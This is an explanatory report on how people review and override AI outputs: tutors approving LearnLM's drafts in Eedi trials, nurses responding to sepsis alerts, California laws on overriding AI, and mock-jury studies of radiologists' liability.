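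Time pressure could also raise the approval rate. After the trial, six tutors handled simulated chats while six others played pupils and opened a new chat every minute. Tutors managed an average of 2.3 chats at once when working alone and 3.5 with LearnLM. Supervised chats took longer, so the estimated number completed per hour rose only from 35 to 41. A typical supervised chat in the trial had about eight turns. At 41 chats an hour, a tutor would have roughly 11 seconds for each draft, or 22 if half the turns were the pupil's. That is enough time to read a short message but leaves little to judge whether the message suits the pupil. The trial itself may have been less hurried, and the paper does not report how long tutors spent on each draft.

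Deference is harder to detect. One tutor said LearnLM had explained some topics better than she probably could have. If she was right, accepting its drafts was sensible, but the same belief could make a tutor less likely to question a poor one. Tutors also only had to be satisfied with a message, not consider it the best possible one, and Groot's account suggests they often approved questions they would not have asked themselves.

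Another study found a similar average, but its teachers differed widely. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 AI-written comments on pupils' and students' short answers, mostly from Brazil. The 117 teachers accepted 77.8 per cent of the comments unchanged, but 57 of them never edited any, while the most active tenth revised about two thirds of their drafts or more. Many teachers saw only a few drafts, so some who never edited may have had no reason to. Still, draft quality alone probably does not explain so wide a range, and Borchers and colleagues warn that teachers may accept drafts because of time pressure or the effort of editing. McKee and colleagues did not publish approval rates for individual tutors.

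The effort of correcting an output can discourage corrections. In an experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply the right figure after rejecting a wrong one accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to reject it. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonus payments made no consistent difference. The participants were online workers rather than professionals, but Eedi's tutors faced a similar choice between approving a draft and typing something better.

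### Separating good drafts from weak checking

Eedi and Google could ask independent maths teachers to review a random sample of the 2,691 drafts that tutors approved unchanged, without telling the teachers that the drafts had been approved. Counting the errors and badly judged questions would show how much the tutors missed, but not why they missed it.

To measure how well tutors check drafts, the platform could occasionally show them one with a planted fault, and block it from reaching the pupil if the tutor approved it. Some of the faults should be misreadings of a pupil's answer or questions that go on too long, since arithmetic slips are easier to spot. The researchers could also vary at random how many chats each tutor handles. If tutors caught most faults with one chat but missed many with four, time pressure would be the likely cause. If they missed many even with one chat, deference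 or inattention would be more likely. The planted faults would have to be rare, because tutors who kept finding them would start checking more carefully.

Another test would have tutors write their own replies to a random sample of pupils' messages before seeing LearnLM's drafts. A close match would suggest that approval reflects real agreement. If a tutor wrote something different but then sent LearnLM's version, other teachers could judge which was better without knowing which was which. Tutors who usually switched to the better message would be learning from the AI, while those who switched regardless of quality would be deferring to it. Writing replies first takes time, so this would suit a study better than daily work.

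### Whether later trials kept the approval step

Eedi and Google DeepMind kept tutor review in their second trial, which began in April 2026. Eedi's *Launched* says that 1,525 pupils at 10 schools were taking part and that a tutor would review every AI message before a pupil saw it. The trial compares ordinary Eedi content, a human tutor, and two versions of the AI tutor, one of which also receives information about the pupil's past work. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each pupil stays in one group for the whole term and takes an independent maths test at the start and end. This design should measure lasting learning better than the first trial did, but again no group receives unchecked messages. Eedi expected results by September 2026, but none appear to have been published by early December.

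*Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) registers a larger trial of Eedi in 28 UK schools with about 15,000 pupils. Half of the schools' year groups will use the platform during the 2026–27 school year. An AI dialogue opens after a wrong answer, and a live tutor joins if the pupil asks for help. The registration does not describe tutors approving the AI's messages. Without that step, the pupil has to notice when an explanation is false, which is hard for someone who has just misunderstood the topic.

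Even rare errors would add up if tutors did not approve the messages. In No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, the education writer Daisy Christodoulou calculates that a pupil who received 50 messages in every maths lesson would see about 12 errors a year at the first trial's error rate. The true number could be higher, because that rate excludes any errors the tutors missed.

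Eedi plans to let the AI run by itself, with a human moderator stepping in when software flags a chat as going off track. Tutors most often changed a draft because the pupil had understood and wanted to move on, and a filter designed to find errors or unsafe content may not flag such a chat.

Other studies have tested AI teaching without anyone approving each message. In Sierra Leone, Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) enrolled 1,763 pupils at 12 schools, where teachers used Gemini in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Black Engineer's *Google and Fab AI Demonstrate AI's Impact on Math Education* reports gains equivalent to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The teachers led the lessons, so they supervised the class rather than each reply. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate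 study. Expert tutors in that project compared pairs of AI-written lesson plans, which is a way to judge quality without anyone approving messages during a live chat.

The British government has not settled how much it wants people to check AI tutors' messages. In April 2026, the Department for Education's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* said that schools would test new tools "under teacher supervision", with the aim of offering successful ones nationally from 2027. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reports that the department later chose six companies, including Eedi. *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) noted that it was unclear how involved human teachers and tutors would be. A teacher with 30 pupils in separate chats could walk around the room and help those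 who were stuck, but could not read every message before it was sent.

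## Nurses, doctors and sepsis alerts in hospitals

Eedi's tutors could rewrite any draft without asking anyone, but a nurse who thinks a sepsis alert is wrong often needs a doctor's agreement to dismiss it, because doctors decide on treatment. Hospitals divide this work differently, and the person authorized to dismiss an alert is not always the one who knows the patient best.

### How a sepsis alert works

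Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which inflammation spreads through the body and organs can fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as a fast heartbeat or a slight fever, have many other causes. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) note in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* that sepsis accounts for 1.7 million hospital stays a year in the United States and that only 49 per cent of patients receive appropriate care.

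A sepsis model calculates a risk score from the patient's electronic record and updates it as new data arrive. When the score passes a threshold, the software notifies a particular member of staff. The hospital may also set a protocol for responding to the alert, usually blood tests, intravenous fluids and antibiotics.

Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, describes the appeal of AI alerts in an interview (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). A patient's heart rate might rise over six hours from 87 to 92, then 107, then 125, and only the last reading sets off an ordinary alarm. A model can detect the trend earlier and combine it with a nurse's notes and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

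### Nurses phoning doctors at Duke

In November 2018, the emergency department at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch, a model built by the hospital's own clinicians and data scientists. Every hour, the model estimates each patient's chance of meeting the hospital's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. An app shows patients as coloured cards, with black for those who already meet the definition and red for those at high risk.

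Rapid-response nurses, who work elsewhere in the hospital, monitor the app. For each black or red card, a nurse reads the patient's record and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that staff order and complete the treatment. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that in the six-month pilot that Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) describe, an average of 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and 7 were at high risk.

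Duke chose nurses to monitor its sepsis alerts because attending physicians had no time to watch another app, as Hao (2023) explains in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*. But this reversed the usual chain of command, and one nurse remembered thinking, "We are going to call ED attendings?" The nurses and doctors also mostly did not know each other.

The nurses had to find ways to make these calls acceptable. They avoided shift changes, asked whether it was a good time to talk, and mentioned details from the patient's record to show that they had read it. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", meaning mending working relationships that a new system has disrupted. They found that the nurses did most of it and that it was often hidden and undervalued. A log of alerts and treatments would include a doctor's order for antibiotics but not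 the nurse's effort to time the call well.

Nurses' tact with doctors may have delayed some treatment. The model was meant to help most in the first hours, but nurses grouped several patients into one call to reduce interruptions, and some waited until the record had enough information for them to feel confident phoning. When a doctor was busy resuscitating someone, a nurse could also wait an hour or two for an answer.

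The nurses seldom pressed a disagreement. One told Sandhu and colleagues, "They are the physician. They're the ones that know the patient." She was partly deferring to rank, but she also pointed out that she was looking at a computer screen and never saw the patients. Another nurse thought it would be easier to urge a doctor to start antibiotics if they worked side by side.

Nurses also had to defend a score they could not explain. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the Duke nurse Dina Sarro recalls doctors asking why the model had flagged a patient: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) argues that developers can earn trust without such explanations, for instance by involving clinicians early and respecting their discretion.

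The doctors were less enthusiastic than the nurses. One complained that ordering blood cultures, a test for infection, reliably led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. Another had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them. Some feared lawsuits if they declined to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. But a call could still be useful, because doctors who distrusted a flag reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner.

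Duke later stopped requiring a call when a doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. This eliminated many calls that gave doctors no new information, and doctors still made the final decision.

Hospital managers reported large improvements in care, but it is hard to tell how much the model contributed. According to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins wondered whether the reminder calls had helped by keeping sepsis in doctors' minds. A fair test of the model would compare these calls with calls from nurses working without it. Sandhu and colleagues interviewed only eight nurses and seven doctors, four of whom had helped to develop the programme. Their interviews are better evidence of how staff experienced the calls than of whether patients benefited.

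### When a nurse needs permission to stop

At other hospitals, the alert starts a protocol. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that a patient with leukaemia had sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong and thought the algorithm had not taken the leukaemia into account. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol unless a doctor approved an override, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Beebe said she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and turned out to be wrong.

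In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, describes refusing to follow the protocol for a sepsis alert. An elderly woman had arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, which triggered the alert, and the charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them prescribed dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

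The woman may well have had sepsis. Hart objected to one step of the treatment rather than to the alert, and a system that offers only "accept" or "dismiss" would not have recorded his objection properly. He had the information that the Duke nurses lacked because he was standing beside the patient, but he depended on a doctor happening to be within earshot. This is Hart's account. The hospital declined to comment on the case but said that AI supports rather than supersedes its staff's judgement.

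Following a false alert also takes staff time. E.C. Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told National Nurses United's magazine *National Nurse* (April-May-June 2024) that he could spend close to an hour on false alerts. He had to call the attending physician, and both then wrote a report. Mitchell told *Scientific American* that about half of the alerts from his hospital's monitoring team were false, though his estimate covers more than sepsis. Kaiser said it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to its care teams.

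Such accounts cannot show how common these problems are. Beebe represents the California Nurses Association at her hospital, and National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, campaigns against how hospitals use AI. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. According to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), they drew on focus groups with 16 nurses and a workshop with about 60, all members of the same union. They acknowledge that they cannot say how widespread the experiences are.

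In an August 2026 Black Book Research survey of 202 nurses, only 38 per cent felt safe overriding AI, and 57 per cent said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. Nearly half used workarounds to reduce alerts, which may be a way of overriding the system that managers never see. The survey covered many kinds of AI, so the figures for sepsis alerts alone could be higher or lower.

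### False alerts for each true case

How often a nurse should override sepsis alerts depends on how often they are wrong. The best-known measurement is of the first sepsis model from Epic, whose electronic records many American hospitals use. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

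| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached the alert threshold | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below it | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. Even counting only one alert per stay, it produced 6,128 false alerts and 843 true ones, or about seven false alerts for each true one. If each false alert took an hour, as in Mitchell's case, nurses would spend about seven hours on false alerts for every real case the model flagged.

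Many of the true alerts added little, because clinicians were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the 843 patients with true alerts had not received antibiotics in time, and staff would have to respond to 38 alerts to reach one such patient.

The ratio of false to true alerts also depends on how common sepsis is on a ward. Suppose the model caught the same 33 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged the same 17 per cent of other patients on every ward. Where one patient in five had sepsis, nurses would get about two false alerts for each true one. Where one in 50 had it, they would get about 25. A rule that makes sense in an emergency department could therefore waste a lot of time on a ward where sepsis is rare.

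At Michigan, a nurse who judged every alert correctly would have dismissed 88 per cent of them, and a manager who counted dismissals as non-compliance would have ranked that nurse among the worst. But a nurse who has just dismissed seven false alerts may dismiss the eighth too quickly, and untreated sepsis can kill. This is a reason to make alerts quick to check, and to raise the alert threshold only if the hospital can accept missing more cases.

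Scientific American reports that Epic has since released a second version. The company says this version performs better and that studies in clinical settings found its model improved outcomes. Michigan's results describe the first version, so they should not be used to judge the second.

The newer paper *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared results at two emergency departments before and after they introduced a different model, COMPOSER. Deaths in hospital from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, and the share of patients who received the full set of recommended treatments rose by 5 percentage points. Other changes over the same period could account for some of these improvements.

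In the COMPOSER study, nurses reported notifying a doctor or other treating clinician in about 55 per cent of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. The nurses may have passed on the alerts that mattered most, or may have been too busy to pass on the rest. Reviewing the cases in which nurses reported no notification would help show whether their filtering improved care.

### Dividing the decision between nurse and doctor

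Duke's nurses had time to study the record but could not see the patient. Bedside nurses such as Hart can, but they may be looking after several other patients. A hospital could use both by having a remote nurse screen the alerts and contact the bedside nurse as well as the doctor. When Duke's nurses called only the doctors, the doctors complained that they had to find the residents and nurses and pass the message on.

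The power to dismiss an alert could also depend on the test or treatment it leads to, since a blood test usually does less harm than a large volume of fluid given to someone with failing kidneys. Nurses could be allowed to pause a risky step immediately, while a doctor would have to examine the patient within a fixed time and decide whether to cancel the step. Without a time limit, a justified pause could become a dangerous delay. The hospital would also have to name a second doctor to call when the first was busy, which would have helped the Duke nurses who waited an hour or more.

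Duke's app let staff place a patient in treatment, continue watching, or record that the patient did not have sepsis. A useful record would also identify who disagreed and give a short reason, even when a nurse objected but followed the protocol. Otherwise, the hospital counts that case as agreement. Staff also need to learn what happened to the patient. Several Duke doctors asked for feedback on cases they had missed and the model had flagged, and nurses could benefit equally from learning which of their objections were right.

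A written right to pause treatment would do little for a nurse who expected to be punished for using it. Managers could promise to judge nurses by what they knew at the time, not by the outcome, whether they overrode an alert or reasonably followed it. Without such protection, a nurse could become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for harm from a protocol she carried out but had no power to stop.

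### Nurses' right to override

National Nurses United's 2024 bill of rights claims that nurses may override AI decisions when clinically appropriate "without the threat of discipline or discharge". This is a union demand, not a legal right. In 2026, California lawmakers considered making parts of it law.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed one of the two main bills, AB 1979, on 30 September. The bill, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, requires hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The hospital association had urged lawmakers in May to vote against an earlier version, arguing that AI tools assist clinicians and save lives (Farouk, 2026, *AB 1979 (Bonta)*). It became neutral after amendments.

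The law strengthens the position of a nurse like Beebe, but it does not clearly let her stop a protocol alone. It protects judgement within a professional's "scope of practice", the tasks that the licence permits. A nurse's scope includes assessing a patient and raising an objection, but it may not include cancelling a doctor's treatment order. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), which describes the July version, says that the relevant regulator would handle violations. Much will depend on whether regulators think a rule requiring a doctor's approval is compatible with a nurse's independent judgement.

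The other bill, AB 2575, dealt more directly with the consequences of disagreeing with an AI. The June text of California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) barred employers from retaliating against workers solely because they had overridden an AI output or relied on one, and let workers complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. It also stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker's failure to override the AI had broken the chain of responsibility, though they could still present evidence that the worker shared the blame.

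An earlier version would also have required hospitals to tell staff that they could override an output when the standard of care required it, but lawmakers removed that requirement in June. By late August, the bill's title covered only liability and workers' rights, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575*. Newsom vetoed the bill but praised its aims and urged lawmakers to return to the subject, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). California requires hospitals to preserve professional judgement, but it did not adopt the bill's specific protection for nurses who use that judgement to reject an AI output.

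Unions have also sought protection through contracts. After a 41-day strike that began in January 2026, nurses at several New York hospitals won a three-year agreement with safeguards against AI. The union later accused Montefiore Medical Center of breaking the agreement by replacing 12 nurses who handled insurance reviews with software, as Thubron reports in *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*. The hospital called the union's claims inaccurate. The dispute concerns jobs, so a union win would not give bedside nurses the power to dismiss alerts.

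A union contract can also give nurses influence before a tool reaches the ward. At UC Davis, Beebe used a contract clause to request a formal discussion about BioButton, a chest sensor that sent alerts about changes in vital signs. Managers went ahead with a pilot but dropped the device after about a year. Beebe said nurses spotted the sickest patients faster than the sensor, while the hospital said the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitoring.

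## Mock juries and radiologists who disagreed with AI

The nurses who objected to sepsis alerts mostly feared discipline from their employers. A doctor who dismisses an AI alert may also face a lawsuit from the patient. Courts have decided very few cases about medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public, and in one study doctors, to judge invented cases.

Most malpractice claims allege *negligence*. The patient has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. A doctor breaches the duty by failing to act as a reasonably careful doctor would in the same position. In the United States, a jury usually decides this after hearing experts hired by each side. German judges rely more on an independent, court-appointed expert, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate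 Malpractice Liability*.

### A missed brain bleed and a missed lung cancer

Michael Bernstein, who studies radiology at Brown University, and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine, and described two radiologists who were being sued for missing something on a scan. One had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other had missed a lung cancer in a patient who died after treatment was delayed. Participants answered yes or no to a single question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

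The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. The first did not mention AI. In the second, an AI system had also found nothing, and in the third it had flagged the abnormality. The fourth repeated the second but added the AI's *false omission rate*, the share of its negative results that are wrong. The fifth repeated the third but added the AI's *false discovery rate*, the share of its alerts that are false.

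In the brain bleed case, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and 50 per cent when the AI had missed the bleed too, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9 per cent did. The lung cancer case followed the same pattern. The AI's failure to spot the cancer neither helped nor harmed the radiologist, with 63.5 per cent siding with the patient, but the rate rose to 78.7 per cent when the AI had flagged it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

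Telling participants the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, more in the brain bleed case than in the lung cancer case. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the brain bleed, giving participants the AI's false omission rate reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. In the lung cancer case, the same information reduced it from 63.5 to 56.4 per cent. Among participants who learned how often the AI's cancer alerts were false, 73.1 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 78.7 per cent of those who did not. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the severity of the outcome, or the disease itself, may explain the difference.

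Bernstein thinks people tend to treat AI as magic, but sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. This could explain why the false discovery rate helped, but not why the false omission rate had a larger effect, because in that version the radiologist and the AI had agreed. Perhaps participants inferred that the bleed must have been hard to see if a system that rarely misses bleeds had missed it.

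Jurors may also have a sound reason to judge a dismissed alert more severely. An alert gives a radiologist who saw nothing on a scan a reason to look again, which a radiologist reading alone would not have. That reason is weaker when more of the alerts are false. About seven in eight of the sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan were false, so a doctor who dismissed one was usually right. Jurors who do not know the false alarm rate cannot tell a careless dismissal from a sensible one that turned out badly. In these cases, they also knew from the start that the alert had been correct.

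### One reading or two

In March 2026, Bernstein's group published a second experiment in *Nature Health*, in which 282 participants judged the same brain bleed case. The AI had flagged the bleed, but the radiologist reported none. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had analysed it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

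About 75 per cent of participants found a breach of duty after the single reading, and 53 per cent after the double reading. If the two groups were about the same size, the true gap could plausibly be 11 to 33 percentage points. The single-reading rate is close to the 72.9 per cent in the first experiment, which makes both results more credible. The double-reading rate is close to the 56 per cent for a radiologist who had no AI, so reading twice may remove most of the extra blame.

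AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* says that jurors may reward a double reading as deliberate and see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. Deference doesn't fit this case well, because the radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions. Participants more probably thought that someone who looks twice is more careful, even though this radiologist missed the bleed both times.

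A second reading takes time, and a hospital that adopts it for legal protection may create a new risk. If the hospital's written rules require double reading, a radiologist who skips the first reading on a busy night breaks them, and a patient's lawyer would probably cite that in court. The experiment also did not cover cases in which the AI misses the abnormality, so it cannot show whether double reading would protect a radiologist in those cases.

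### Accepting and rejecting treatment advice

The radiologists in these experiments had missed something, but other researchers have studied doctors who deliberately accept or reject an AI's treatment advice. Legal scholars had feared that following unusual advice would increase doctors' risk of liability, because malpractice law tends to favour standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this on 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They found that accepting unusual advice was no riskier than rejecting it, and that accepting standard advice was safer.

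Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where they surveyed both the public and doctors. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy dose. The system recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

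| AI's advice and doctor's decision | American public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. But a doctor who rejects standard advice also gives non-standard treatment, so this comparison mixes two possible faults. The table's figures for Americans separate the two. A doctor scored 0.42 points higher for giving the dose the AI had recommended, whether that dose was standard or not. Giving the standard dose added only 0.29 points, so in this experiment agreeing with the AI protected an American doctor slightly more than following ordinary practice did.

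German doctors, who resemble the experts German courts appoint, appeared to give the AI even more weight when the treatment was non-standard. They rated a non-standard dose 0.76 points higher if the AI had recommended it, while the difference among the German public was only 0.07 points. However, the sample of doctors was small, and the difference between their reactions to standard and non-standard advice was not statistically significant.

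Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three groups view accepting and rejecting non-standard advice as equivalent. Their equivalence test was loose, since it allowed a difference of half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points for the American public. For the German doctors, the plausible range ran from a slight preference for rejection to a 0.67-point preference for acceptance, nearly as large as the 0.72-point penalty for rejecting standard advice. The data are consistent with doctors having a free choice when an AI departs from standard care, but also with some pressure to accept its advice.

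The study has other limitations. It used one cancer case, and the final analysis excluded almost half of the American participants because they had not finished the survey or had failed attention checks. Participants also gave ratings rather than verdicts, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so even a doctor who rejected standard advice seemed more reasonable than not.

### Why doctors may order more tests

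In the mock-jury results, a radiologist who missed an abnormality was more likely to lose if the AI had flagged it, but gained little or no protection if the AI had missed it too. Using AI would not necessarily increase the number of successful lawsuits, because the alerts should also prevent some of the misses.

If radiologists without AI missed 100 brain bleeds and every one led to a lawsuit, patients would win 56 cases at the mock jurors' rates. If an AI flagged 60 of those bleeds and the radiologists dismissed every flag, patients would win about 64. If the radiologists instead acted on just 11 of the flags, patients would win fewer than 56, because those 11 patients would have no missed bleed to sue over. A radiologist who takes alerts seriously could therefore be legally safer with AI than without it.

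Radiologists do not know which alerts are correct. Dismissing a false alert spares the patient a test, but dismissing a correct one exposes the radiologist to extra blame. Acting on an alert carries little legal risk, since patients seldom sue over an unnecessary scan. Courts never see the alerts that radiologists rightly dismissed, because those patients came to no harm. A radiologist who wanted only to avoid lawsuits would therefore order a further test even when fairly sure that the AI was wrong.

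In the German screening study PRAIM, radiologists overrode 1,156 prompts to reconsider an examination. If they had accepted these prompts for fear of a lawsuit, and consensus panels had recalled the same share of women as after the accepted prompts, about 580 more women would have returned for tests. Some of them might have had cancer, so some of the extra tests might have been useful. In stroke care, excessive caution can harm patients directly, because the drug t-PA works best soon after a stroke and a false alert about bleeding could delay it for a patient who needs it.

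The experiments measured jurors' judgements rather than doctors' decisions, so it is a prediction that doctors will behave this way. Radiologists do worry about lawsuits. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of members of the Society of Breast Imaging in which over 52 per cent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, the third most common answer. Some institutions permanently keep the AI's findings on the stored images, so a patient's lawyer may be able to show exactly what the radiologist dismissed. Tacconelli and colleagues note that legal risk can also affect doctors indirectly, through hospital policies and insurers' efforts to limit claims.

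### Moral crumple zones in the jury experiments

The jury experiments partly test Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. If people instinctively protect the technology at the expense of the nearest human, they should blame a radiologist about as much when the AI makes the same mistake as when there is no AI. Bernstein and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The radiologist's share of adverse verdicts did not fall when the AI also missed the lung cancer, and the apparent reduction for the brain bleed was small.

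But Elish's term refers to people with little control, and these radiologists had a great deal. They could examine the scan themselves, and nobody required them to follow the AI. Holding them responsible for missing a visible abnormality is ordinary professional accountability. A nurse bound by a sepsis protocol is much closer to Elish's operators, but the mock jurors in these studies did not judge a case like that.

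The experiments support a narrower claim, that people blame those who visibly had a chance to prevent the harm. Blame rose sharply when there was an AI alert, which makes that chance easy to see. The Therac-25 radiotherapy accidents also fit this pattern. The machine sometimes displayed obscure error messages, but these did not reveal an overdose, and the technicians escaped most of the public blame.

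Bernstein and colleagues asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and Tacconelli and colleagues asked whether the doctor's decision was reasonable. Both studies are also limited because neither question let participants divide responsibility among the doctor, the hospital that installed the system and the company that built it. Someone who thought the hospital was mainly at fault could still answer that the radiologist had breached a duty. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Mock jurors given the same options might also divide the blame.

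Jurors in a real trial would also hear rival experts, question one another's reasoning and have to reach a verdict together, whereas the study participants read a short description and answered alone. A defence lawyer who presented the AI's error rate would have to defend the figure against a lawyer trying to discredit it. These studies are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effects in court, although the similar results across several samples make the direction more believable.

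### Claims against the manufacturer

A patient can also try to sue the company that made the AI. In a negligence claim, the patient would have to prove that the company was careless, perhaps by overstating how well its system worked. A *product liability* claim is usually easier. In England and Wales, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers responsible for harm from defective products, so the patient has to prove the defect and the harm but not carelessness.

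The difficulty is that English courts have held that software is not a product for the purposes of the 1987 Act, as *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) explains. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues guidance on how English law applies to new technology, took a similar view in a consultation document on AI harms in early 2026. It thought the Act would cover AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but generally not AI supplied on its own. On that reasoning, a patient harmed by an AI inside a scanner might have a claim that a patient harmed by the same AI on a hospital's computer would not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review product liability, and European legislators are already extending their rules to AI.

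The Taskforce also saw advantages in negligence law, which can take account of everyone involved. A court could hold a manufacturer responsible for exaggerating its system's accuracy and a hospital responsible for failing to test the system before use. Phillips adds that courts consider professional bodies' guidance when they decide what a reasonable doctor would do. These bodies could therefore reduce the uncertainty by specifying what a doctor should check before accepting an AI output and when a double reading is necessary.

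Contracts can also protect a developer. In an Alabama wrongful death case over a tool that screened patients for heart abnormalities, the developer avoided liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). This is stronger evidence for a moral crumple zone than the jury experiments, because a company used the doctor's responsibility for the final decision as a defence. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are increasingly holding AI companies responsible for what their systems do, so such clauses may protect other developers less.

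### Dividing the responsibility

Medical Protection, a British not-for-profit organisation that supports health professionals facing claims, said in a June 2026 report that clinicians may be accused of negligence if they reject an AI output that turns out to be right. If they follow one that turns out to be wrong, they may become what the organisation calls a "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim despite having little control over the system. Medical Protection wants Parliament to change product liability law so that patients can more easily claim from the manufacturer.

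The experiments support the first half of this warning better than the second. Participants judged doctors more harshly for rejecting an AI's standard advice, but were fairly lenient towards doctors who accepted advice that led to harm. Medical Protection also has an interest in the outcome, because claims against manufacturers would spare its members. Its argument is still strong where doctors cannot check an output, since the law would then require them to guess.

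In its annual survey, the American Medical Association (AMA, 2026), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, found that 81 per cent of doctors now use AI at work and that they ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory measures that would increase their trust in it. On 13 October 2026, the AMA released a governance framework that proposes assigning accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*).

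On 29 October, the AMA followed this with a liability framework that gives doctors, developers and health systems separate duties. The framework also criticises indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Under such a clause, a customer agrees to cover some of the vendor's legal costs, so a hospital could pay for a fault in software it cannot inspect. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when so much of the system's development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

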